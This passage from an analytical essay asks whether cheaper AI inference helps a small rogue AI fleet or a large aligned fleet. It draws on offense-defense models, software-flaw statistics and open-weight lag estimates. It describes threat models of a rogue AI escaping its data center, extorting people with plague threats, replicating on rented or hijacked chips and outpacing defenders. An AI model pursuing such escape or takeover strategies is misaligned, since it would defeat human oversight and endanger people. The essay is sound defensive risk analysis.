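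With ten dangers, the total risk falls back to 5% only if each defense fails about 0.5% of the time. In the ratio formula with r = 1, a 5% chance of failure corresponds to 19 defenders per attacker, and a 0.5% chance to nearly 200. So a ratio that seems safe against one danger can be much too low when there are ten.

Thresholds can produce the same effect within a single rogue fleet. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 copies. Before the gain, the rogue AI in the running example can attempt only one attack, and the formula gives it a 1% chance against 99,000 defenders. After the gain, it can attempt ten different attacks at once, each with 1,000 copies against 99,000 defenders. Each attack still has a 1% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10%, even though defenders still outnumber attackers 99 to 1. This depends on the threshold, because without it the rogue AI could have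 split its original 1,000 copies into ten groups of 100 and got the same odds.

All of these figures assume that the defenses fail independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Early detection of new viruses would help against many pathogens, so the same investment could prevent several failures. The chance of at least one failure among the ten defenses would be 5%, the same as for a single danger, if they always held or failed together, and 50% if no two ever failed at once. Correlation therefore usually lowers the risk of at least one failure, but defenses that fail together leave people without a backup.

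The 5% is also only an example. Barak assumes that the defenders dominate, so he might put the chance of failure far lower. At 0.1% per danger, ten dangers would add up to only about 1%. Barak replied to Scher that the argument seemed to assume an infinite offense-defense ratio. Scher answered that he expects the ratio to be finite for the vast majority of technologies. But he argued that some of the ratios may be high, that people will have to meet them all very quickly, and that he had seen no public argument strong enough to justify optimism about every one.

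### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Scher suspects that ordinary defense can't work against some technologies, and that the only protection is to stop anyone from using them. Nick Bostrom built his vulnerable world hypothesis around this possibility. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

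In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make at home from common materials such as glass and a battery. He thinks civilization would not survive, because some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use the weapons. *AI Safety in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that applies the hypothesis to AI, points out that others might use such a weapon in self-defense or for gain without wanting to end the world.

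Absolute numbers matter most in this case. If one person in a million were willing to use a homemade nuclear weapon, the peaceful majority would outnumber them 999,999 to 1, but there would still be about 8,000 attackers. The majority would be safe only if it could use its size to find and stop nearly all of them beforehand. Similarly, if a black-ball technology took a fixed amount of AI labor to develop, each fall in the cost of inference would let more actors afford to develop it.

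In Bostrom's hypothesis, civilization is in danger only as long as governments remain weak at preventive policing and at cooperating with one another. He discusses universal surveillance as a possible, though drastic, remedy. Barak, who points to the speed of the pandemic response, suggests that in an extreme case governments could now keep people at home for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while experts worked on a solution, which may have been unthinkable when Bostrom was writing.

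Greenblatt doubted that this would help against mirror bacteria and thought it might do harm. Another commenter argued that the COVID measures worked only because the virus wasn't deadlier, and that fighting the pandemic cost far more than creating one would. If so, the pandemic shows both that governments can act quickly and that attack can be much cheaper than defense.

A large aligned fleet could carry out surveillance, and cheaper inference would make this more practical, but the surveillance would itself be dangerous. Barak warns that deeply embedded AI could make it much easier for governments to monitor and control people. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same dilemma, in which too little control lets dangerous actors and technologies spread, while too much risks stagnation or totalitarian rule. Anyone who relies on preventing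 every attack in advance has to accept some risk of stagnation or totalitarian rule.

### Threats that the majority can't copy

Christiano listed eleven ways in which his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might not learn to build aligned AI at all. Several of the others would give a small rogue fleet disproportionately large influence for its size.

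One asymmetry is that humans are fragile. Aligned AI has to keep people alive in order to serve them, but an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't. The rogue AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. The defenders could threaten its hardware, but they couldn't make the same threat back. Christiano notes that the asymmetry might run the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. He also thinks that aligned AI could, as a last resort, store people somewhere safe and revive them later. Most people would be very unhappy about this, and he considers it almost certainly unnecessary.

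Bargaining raises a similar problem. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the 99% can't copy this threat because they would be destroying their own share. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem is but thought it could be a big deal. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* traces the problem to Taylor's premise that the total is fixed.

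Cheaper inference matters for such threats because carrying them out takes a minimum number of copies. A rogue fleet too small to make a plague can't credibly threaten one. If it grows past that minimum, it gains bargaining power that 990,000 aligned copies may be unable to cancel, unless they can find a vaccine or disable the fleet first.

Two more items on Christiano's list change the effective ratio. First, a rogue fleet with one simple goal could act as a single coalition, while people with many different goals might fail to organize 99 coalitions that work as well. Christiano thinks people have reasonable ways to coordinate, so he doesn't expect this to be a big problem. Second, people care about things other than long-run influence. If a rogue AI with 1% of resources spent all of them on gaining influence and everyone else spent a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with around 10%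 of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that the majority could partly reverse, for example by taxing savings.

Carlsmith adds several asymmetries in what the two sides are willing to do. A rogue AI might lie, steal or use strategies that cause suffering, while agents with good values refuse. It might also act without considering whether it is making a mistake. He gives special attention to "locust-like" values, the desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Two sides that both want to use resources later have a reason to agree not to waste them, but an agent that likes consuming them for its own sake has no such reason. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with the very long run, including competition to settle other galaxies, so for a rogue fleet of thousands of copies, locust-like values matter less than the willingness to do harm.

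Scher goes further and claims that human extinction and loss of control favor the attacker. He thinks that with similar resources, the side trying to destroy humanity would win. He calls people "flesh bags that die easily" and expects that extorting a small number of them with credible threats would be enough to gain control. He cites mass shootings and the assassination of 8% of US presidents as evidence that people who set out to do harm often succeed, though he concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be quite hard. But his claim assumes similar resources, and the defenders in the running example have 99 times as much. The claim would undermine the symmetry argument only if the attacker's advantage were that large, and for biotechnology and autonomous weapons he says only that the ratio is somewhere between 1 to 1 and 1,000 to 1.

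### Defenses with a minimum size

Defenses can have thresholds too. Scher himself gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth 200 years ago. Stopping it would have taken finite resources, but far more than people in 1825 could have mustered in a few years. Only growth helps a civilization in that position, even if every hostile actor grows equally fast.

Suppose that protecting the world's important software takes a single project with 400,000 copies, which would find and fix flaws faster than attackers could use them. In the running example, the aligned fleet is too small for this project at 99,000 copies but large enough at 990,000. The efficiency gain that makes the 5,000-copy attack possible also makes this defense possible.

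The outcome then depends on which side reaches its threshold first, so the ratio matters again. If the two fleets grow together at 99 aligned copies to 1 rogue copy, the aligned fleet has 495,000 copies when the rogue fleet reaches the 5,000 it needs for the attack. Any defense that needs fewer than 495,000 copies can be staffed before then. If only 9,000 of every 99,000 aligned copies work on defense, the cutoff drops to 45,000. The 400,000-copy project would then come too late, because the rogue fleet would have more than 44,000 copies by the time the defenders could staff it.

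## The case that growth on both sides ends up favoring defense

Some defenses need a minimum number of AI copies to work. They become possible once the aligned fleet is large enough, as long as the thing it protects doesn't grow just as fast. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built a general theory on this idea in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They call the pattern in which growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

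### A balance that changes with size

Earlier scholars often expressed the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. This implies that the attacker would need $6 million to beat a defender who has spent $2 million, and that the same ratio holds at any scale. The symmetry argument relies on the same assumption, with AI copies in place of dollars.

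Garfinkel and Dafoe drop that assumption. They start from a contest success function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of efforts, and derive two measures from it:

> ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success)
>
> success-from-a-ratio = F(D ÷ R, D), the attacker's success when the defender invests R times as much

Both measures can change as D grows, but the symmetry argument requires success at a given ratio to stay constant. Neither measure includes the advantage of striking first, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat separately.

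### Armies on a border

Their model of a ground invasion is the simplest example of why the measure might not stay flat. Suppose an attacker can cross a border at ten places, and at most 1,000 soldiers can fight usefully at each one. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker sends 1,000 soldiers to as many places as it can.

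If each army has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker meets 100 defenders, loses 200 soldiers and gets 800 through. With 2,000 on each side, it attacks in two places and gets 1,200 through. With 4,000 on each side, only 800 get through. With 5,000 on each side, 500 defenders hold every crossing. The attacker loses all 1,000 soldiers it sends to each crossing it attacks, so nobody gets through.

At first, the attacker benefits because it can concentrate its forces and the defender can't. But the border has only ten crossings, each with limited room, so a growing defending army eventually fills them all. A rogue fleet that concentrates on one poorly defended target could lose its advantage in the same way, if only so many copies can usefully attack one target at once.

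Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used deception to make the German army spread out over many possible landing sites, and by the end some Allied beaches were congested. They suggest that Germany could have defended every plausible site more comfortably if both sides had had much larger forces. Nobody can test that claim, but a more detailed model of ground combat from 1991, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same rise and fall.

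### Flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model is closer to what AI copies would do. An attacker wants *zero days*, software flaws that it knows about and the software's developers don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share f of them. The attacker finds 100 × f flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction 1 − f of those, so

> flaws that only the attacker knows = 100 × f × (1 − f)

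The paper's general formula, min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N, gives the same result when both sides make the same effort. N is the number of flaws, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in expected discoveries.

If the defender instead searches ten times as hard, we can model this as ten independent searches that each find a share f of the flaws. The defender then misses a given flaw with probability (1 − f)^10.

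| Share the attacker finds | Attacker's secret flaws, equal effort | Attacker's secret flaws, defender searches ten times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 9 | Almost none |
| 99% | 1 | Almost none |

With equal effort, the attacker's stock peaks at 25 flaws, when each side has found half of all flaws. If the defender puts in ten times as much effort, the stock peaks at about 3.5, when the attacker has found only 9%. The peak is even lower, at 2.5 flaws, in the paper's basic model, which assumes that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. In that model, by the time the attacker has found 10% of the flaws, the defender has found them all, so the attacker's stock is empty.

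The effect of a tenfold efficiency gain therefore depends on where the two sides start. If the attacker finds 1% of the flaws and the defender searches ten times as hard, the attacker has about 0.9 secret flaws. A tenfold gain for both sides raises this to 3.5, and a second tenfold gain cuts it to about 0.003, even though the defender still searches ten times as hard as the attacker.

At the 99 to 1 ratio of the running example, the peak would be about 0.37 flaws per 100, assuming every aligned copy searched for flaws. If the world's software had a million serious flaws, the attacker would still have about 3,700 of them to itself at the peak.

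The model also explains an older disagreement among security researchers. In 2005, Eric Rescorla argued that searching for flaws hardly helps defenders, because they rarely find the ones attackers have found. In the model, his argument is correct when f is small. If each side finds 1% of the flaws, the defender's search removes only 1% of those the attacker has found. The argument stops being correct when searches become thorough.

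The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently is questionable if both use similar AI. If equal effort always found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would never have a secret flaw, however much effort both sides made. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that searches by automated tools might overlap more than searches by people, which would favor the defender and might offset the attacker's early gains. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also says that two searches with the same model would probably overlap a lot. But attackers who know which parts of a program automated tools have already covered look elsewhere.

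The post describes the change as a move from sparse to dense searching. Its author guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs that people had it review. If so, the defenders of those programs are already past the peak in the table. The estimate doesn't cover programs that nobody has reviewed.

### What the pattern requires

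Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. The first is that a fully defended point is safe. The second is that the defender can fully defend every point if it spends enough. The third is that at some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a gap. The fourth is that an attack achieves something if it succeeds at even one point and fails if it succeeds at none.

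Missile defense probably fails the requirement that a defender can cover everything. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, which on average means 2.5 out of ten or 25 out of 100. The damage grows in proportion to the attack, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same. A ship with enough interceptors might surround itself with a wall of them, but they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones could hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think full coverage is more plausible there, though far from certain.

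Biology may be closer to the missile case. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of an AI that is very good at predicting proteins but still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker AI. Finding the danger doesn't remove it there, and an efficiency gain could add dangers faster than cures.

### Fixing, watching and checking

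The economist Tom Cunningham has sketched four simple contests that distinguish these cases. His post is an informal draft, and he describes its theory as very loose, but he usefully asks what a defender can do about a weakness after finding it.

| Contest | What the defender does | Example | Side that better AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing holes | Finds a hole and closes it for good | Repairing flaws in a program | Defender |
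| Watching holes | Finds a hole but can only guard it | Monitoring an old machine that nobody can update | Attacker |
| Verifying items | Checks a quality that the item itself reveals | Inspecting a shipment of wool | Defender |
| Examining items | Judges from appearance a fact that lies outside the item | Deciding whether a historical document is genuine | Attacker |

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders fix holes, which eventually run out. If defenders must watch the holes instead, they have limited attention. A guard who can watch ten holes is safe when attackers know of ten, but leaves 90 unwatched when they know of 100.

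In the last two contests, the attacker offers something and the defender decides whether to accept it. If inspecting the item can show whether it is bad, a perfect AI inspector catches every bad item. If the answer depends on something outside the item, such as who wrote a document, a perfect AI can produce a forgery that looks exactly like the real thing, so closer inspection doesn't help. Cunningham guesses that AI will favor defenders in server break-ins and attackers in targeted phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim).

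Cheaper inference could change his answer for the watching contest. He assumes that the defender's ability to watch grows more slowly than the number of holes, which is plausible for human guards. But if AI copies do the watching, a tenfold gain lets defenders guard ten times as many holes. The contest then depends on the ratio again, provided the copies notice what a human guard would. Copies can't help in the same way with examining items, because the items don't contain the information the defender needs.

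### New code keeps adding flaws

The software model assumes that nobody adds flaws during the contest, but companies write new code all the time, and AI helps them write more. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defense would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which new flaws keep arriving. Defenders have to discover each flaw, which then joins a queue for repair, while attackers who are exploiting a flaw attract other attackers to it. In one example, attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times before defenders repair it. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, that average becomes infinite.

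This happens because the attackers' growth outpaces the defenders' searching. The number of attackers on a flaw grows at the arrival rate minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. Doubling the arrival rate from 0.4 to 0.8 while the leaving rate stays at 0.25 raises net growth from 0.15 to 0.55, but the defenders' discovery rate only doubles, from 0.25 to 0.50. The average harm is infinite because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attackers, though most flaws do much less harm.

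The result depends on which rates AI is assumed to change. By the paper's formula, if attackers also finished and left twice as fast, the average would fall to about 7. If every rate doubled, including the rate at which new flaws appear, it would stay at 34, because the same events would happen in half the time. Under the paper's assumptions, a gain of 20% on both sides cuts the average to about 18, while any gain above about 1.7 times makes it infinite. Defense therefore gains first, which is the opposite of the order in Garfinkel and Dafoe. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that running out of holes isn't guaranteed.

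In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) modeled AI speeding up the arrival, exploitation and repair of flaws by the same factor, and found that the rate of successful attacks could still rise more than proportionally. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of flaws. If attackers exploit 5% of the 1,000 flaws that appear each month, 50 attacks succeed. If all three rates double, the share is still 5%, but 100 attacks succeed.

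The best reply is that AI can also reduce the number of new flaws. Developers could use it to search code before release, so that new programs ship with few flaws. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions proposals to rewrite large existing programs with AI to make them more secure, though it leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Both measures cost money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defense, since an attacker who invests has the advantage at any scale over a defender who doesn't.

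### The attacker needs only one

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber operations, repeats the common observation that defenders must secure everything while attackers need to succeed only once. The average number of secret flaws understates this problem. When each side has found 99% of a program's 100 flaws, the attacker has one secret flaw on average and about a 63% chance of having at least one. To bring that chance down to 5%, each side would need to find about 99.95% of the flaws.

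A larger defending fleet makes this much easier. At 99 to 1, the chance that the attacker has at least one secret flaw peaks at about 31%, then falls to about 0.05% after another tenfold gain for both sides. So growth on both sides still ends up favoring defense when an attacker needs only one flaw, but the dangerous period lasts longer because the defenders have to be nearly finished before they are safe.

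Defenders can also use several barriers, so that one flaw isn't enough to let an intruder in. Suppose an intruder has to get past three barriers without being detected, and has a 10% chance at each. One attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success. A fourth barrier cuts this to about 1%, so one more barrier cancels a tenfold increase in attempts. This works only if the barriers fail independently. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) also finds that small changes in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders get past barriers, matter as much as very large changes in the number of attacks. In the three-barrier example, if slower detection doubled the intruder's chance at each barrier, an attempt would be eight times as likely to succeed. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example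 by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

The evidence from direct contests is limited. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that AI attackers and defenders performed about equally well in live competitions where the defenders had to keep their services running, but competitions don't reflect how slowly real organizations make repairs.

### Holes that stay open

Defenders can know about a flaw and still be unable to fix it. Many industrial and household devices rarely or never get updates, and some older ones can't receive them. Defenders of these devices have to watch for attacks instead, and publishing a fix for newer machines can show attackers how to break into the old ones.

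Live intrusions, in which an attacker moves around inside a victim's network, don't run out in the same way either. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* expects AI flaw-finding to mostly benefit defenders in the long run, but considers intrusions strongly favorable to attackers. Many small organizations have weak defenses and have been fairly safe only because skilled criminals didn't have time for them. Cheaper AI copies remove that protection. In the invasion model, much of the border had no soldiers on it, and there were too few attackers to reach it.

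### How long the dangerous period lasts

A defender who eventually wins may still lose everything before then. The software model can roughly estimate how long that dangerous period could last. Suppose each side starts by finding 1% of the flaws and becomes three times as efficient every year, about the gain Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better algorithms. The attacker's stock of flaws would then grow for almost four years and return to its starting level about five and a half years after the start. If the defender searched ten times as hard, the whole period would last a little over three years.

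These durations depend on an invented starting point, and buying more chips would shorten them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous, since the extra effort helps attackers while the greater overlap between searches helps defenders. Their shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that continued progress will make it feasible to find and repair every flaw in a given piece of software. They add that there is reason to worry that attackers will benefit most before then.

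### Has the balance ever shifted for long?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues from history that hopes and fears about shifts in this balance are usually exaggerated. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s for both attackers and defenders, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year has varied enormously since 1400, but Tabarrok sees almost no long-run trend in it, despite the change from swords to aircraft.

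He suggests that the balance matters less than people think because attackers are also defenders. A country that invades another has to hold the territory, and hackers have to protect their own computers. His later post, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds that defenders spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier. This partly answers the worry that companies won't invest, but only where those who would suffer the loss control the spending and have time to react.

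The history of computing is the closest precedent for an efficiency gain that reaches everyone, and it supports the symmetry argument better than Garfinkel and Dafoe's. After a ten-million-fold gain, defenders still hadn't run out of flaws to fix. This is probably because the amount of software grew along with computing power, and because people did most of the searching for flaws, so cheaper computing didn't increase the searching much. AI copies could remove the limit on searching.

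Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees that the subject needs better evidence but doubts that war deaths provide it, because an era that favors defense can still have long, deadly wars, such as the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead, and notes that four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest groups could have held 100,000 years ago. Territory is also an imperfect measure, since governing a large area takes roads and administration as well as weapons. Military historians don't generally describe the balance as stable. An article from the US National Defense University's NDU Press (2021) describes a "constantly shifting balance", driven by social, economic and political changes as well as technology.

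O'Keefe also points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide don't appear in the record before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. A commenter replied that this may only show that modern wars involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of Britain's population, by the commenter's figure, but hardly affected the global total.

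His objection about timing is more damaging to the optimistic case. Attackers have conquered or destroyed many societies, and it didn't help those societies that the attackers' advantage later faded. A rogue AI would need an advantage only long enough to take control permanently. Because humans are fragile in the way Christiano described, it might also escape the limit that Tabarrok thinks keeps attackers in check. An AI that could make the air unbreathable without endangering itself, to take O'Keefe's example, would have no reason to develop a defense that people could copy.

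## Who gets the gain first, and how much of it goes to defense

If a short-lived advantage is enough for a rogue AI to take control, it matters which side an efficiency gain reaches first. The symmetry argument relies on two assumptions, that both sides get the gain together and that defenders use their share for defense. The evidence supports the first fairly well, since the owners of most of the world's chips are usually also the first to get new methods. The second depends on companies, which have commercial reasons to use their share for other things.

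### The access effect and the performance effect

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examine who benefits when AI becomes cheaper to train. Their paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separates two effects. The *access effect* is that any given level of ability gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a more capable model than before, which helps rich developers as well as poor ones.

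Suppose a dangerous ability X takes 100 units of training to reach and a worse one, Y, takes 1,000. A large company can afford 100 units and a small group 10. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the small group reaches X, but the company reaches Y at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead while older abilities spread. These investors could use their lead for defense, for example by using a Y model to find software flaws before anyone with an X model can exploit them. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a discovery and its spread the "critical period".

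The model assumes that everyone gets the same improvements and that nobody changes their spending. Heim and Pilz think real leaders may do better than the model predicts, because they have raised their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. But a developer that publishes an AI system's weights gives away that system's abilities at once.

A lead in ability may also shrink by itself. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a calculation in which one developer multiplies its training budget by 3.6 every year while another always spends $1,000. The gap in how well their models predict text grows at first and then narrows, because each increase in computing adds less than the one before. The researchers make an exception for competitive settings, where a small difference in skill can have a large effect. Breaking into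 computer networks may be one such setting.

Even if AI models' abilities converge, the company with more chips can run more copies, or faster ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown think this could give it a substantial advantage over anyone using a model that has spread.

### What carries over from training to inference

Only part of the rest of their argument applies to inference. Cheaper inference has an access effect, because more people can afford to run 1,000 copies of a given model, and a performance effect, because a company with a million chips can run more copies on them. But a training lead lets a company do things its rivals can't do at all, while a larger fleet mostly lets it do more of the same things. If both sides get the same gain, the ratio in the running example stays at 99 to 1. The company improves that ratio only if it has the new method earlier, most likely because its own engineers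 invented it and kept it secret.

If such secrets take six months to get out, the defenders' copies would be about 1.7 times as efficient as the rogue ones, assuming the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better algorithms. The effective ratio would rise from 99 to 1 to about 171 to 1. That helps, but much less than the original hardware advantage. It also works only if the companies with the secrets do the defending, since a hospital or a water utility wouldn't have them either.

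### How long a lead lasts

Outsiders cannot easily see how fast secret serving methods spread. Researchers have better data on *lead time* in ability, the period when one side has a capability the other still lacks. They compare *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer, with the best open-weight ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and several longer attacks on simulated networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed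 ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability over the first months of 2026. On hacking alone, Barry compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models that October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete and found a lag of just under six months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

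| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking, but Barry's later estimate is no shorter, and AISI and Barry used different tests. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, and found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On present evidence, a lag of about half a year is a reasonable working figure.

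A few months can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberate weak points. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders and a router mistake made the attack easier, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded companies. But it shows that neighboring generations can differ sharply.

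In other tests the gap was small. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated companies. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker with little money could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model. Defenders with access to the restricted model would then have the more capable model but get fewer attempts per dollar.

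Open-weight models also reach defenders who have no access to restricted ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

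### A stolen copy has no lag

Open-weight models lag behind the leading ones, which protects people against attackers who have to wait for a public release, but not against a rogue copy of a leading model. A copy that escapes from its developer's data center is as capable as the best AI the defenders have, and one that escapes before the model goes on sale is more capable than any AI outside that company. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the large investor gets each ability first, but this doesn't reassure defenders here, because the rogue AI is the large investor's model.

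A rogue AI's position gets worse with time, though. Training a successor takes far more chips than running a few thousand copies, so it would probably be stuck with the weights it took while the defenders' models improved. After six months, it might be like GPT-5.6 Sol trying to break into a network that Astra can enter at will. It could still adopt better tools and serving software, and it could switch to a newer open-weight model if one overtook it. The best open-weight models trail by about half a year, so switching would limit its lag to roughly that.

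A rogue AI would therefore be most dangerous, relative to the defenders' models, in the first months after its escape, when it would also have had the least time to gather chips.

### How much hardware a rogue AI could get

The running example gives the rogue side 1% of the world's hardware. Chips are geographically concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A data center in Texas may rent its chips to customers anywhere, so their location doesn't determine who uses them. Still, if most chips are in one country, its government could order a large share of the world's operators to check their customers or switch machines off.

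Total computing capacity is also growing. Bogaart and colleagues find that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate and a rogue AI kept the chips it had, its share would fall from 1% to 0.4% in a year, and the ratio against it would rise from 99 to 1 to about 249 to 1. Efficiency gains that reached both sides wouldn't change this. To hold its share, the rogue AI would have to keep acquiring chips as fast as the world's richest companies do.

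In 2024 METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat model it calls *rogue replication*. In it, AI agents that nobody controls could earn or steal money, spend it on computing power and use that power to run more copies of themselves, which would bring in more money. This growth depends on how much a copy earns compared with what it costs to run.

AISI's tests give a rough idea of what it costs to run a copy. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against the simulated network lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, according to Help Net Security. A typical GPT-6 Astra run cost about $10 an hour. At $11 an hour, running a copy around the clock would cost about $96,000 a year.

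| Rogue fleet | Cost per year today | After a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies | About $1 million | About $100,000 |
| 1,000 copies | About $96 million | About $9.6 million |
| 10,000 copies | About $960 million | About $96 million |

A fleet of 1,000 is thus expensive by the standards of most criminal groups, and a tenfold gain would bring it within reach of many more. The estimate is crude because it treats each run as a single copy and uses a price that probably includes the seller's profit, which a rogue AI running its own weights would avoid. A rogue AI on hijacked machines would pay nothing until somebody noticed. A weaker open-weight model could also be far cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attack using 100 million tokens cost AISI's testers roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

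### Do efficiency gains work on scattered chips?

A rogue AI that hijacked thousands of separate computers might not get the full gain that a data center gets. Much of the efficiency of modern inference comes from *batching*, which means running many copies in step on the same chips. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes as long for one copy as for fifty. Suppose the read takes 20 milliseconds and each copy's own calculations take another 0.5 milliseconds. One copy running alone uses 20.5 milliseconds of chip time per token. Fifty copies running together use 45 milliseconds to produce fifty tokens, or 0.9 milliseconds per token, which is about 23 times as efficient.

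A rogue AI with a few dozen chips in one building could batch nearly as well as anyone. It would have more trouble with chips in different places, because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Operators split them over several, which have to pass results to one another for every token. If a model filled 25 home graphics cards and each handover over the internet took 20 milliseconds, a copy would produce two tokens a second, against the 40 assumed in the first section's example. The cards could serve other copies while they waited, so the fleet's total output might not fall as much. But each copy would take 20 times as long to finish its job, which is a serious handicap in an operation that has to finish before the defenders find it.

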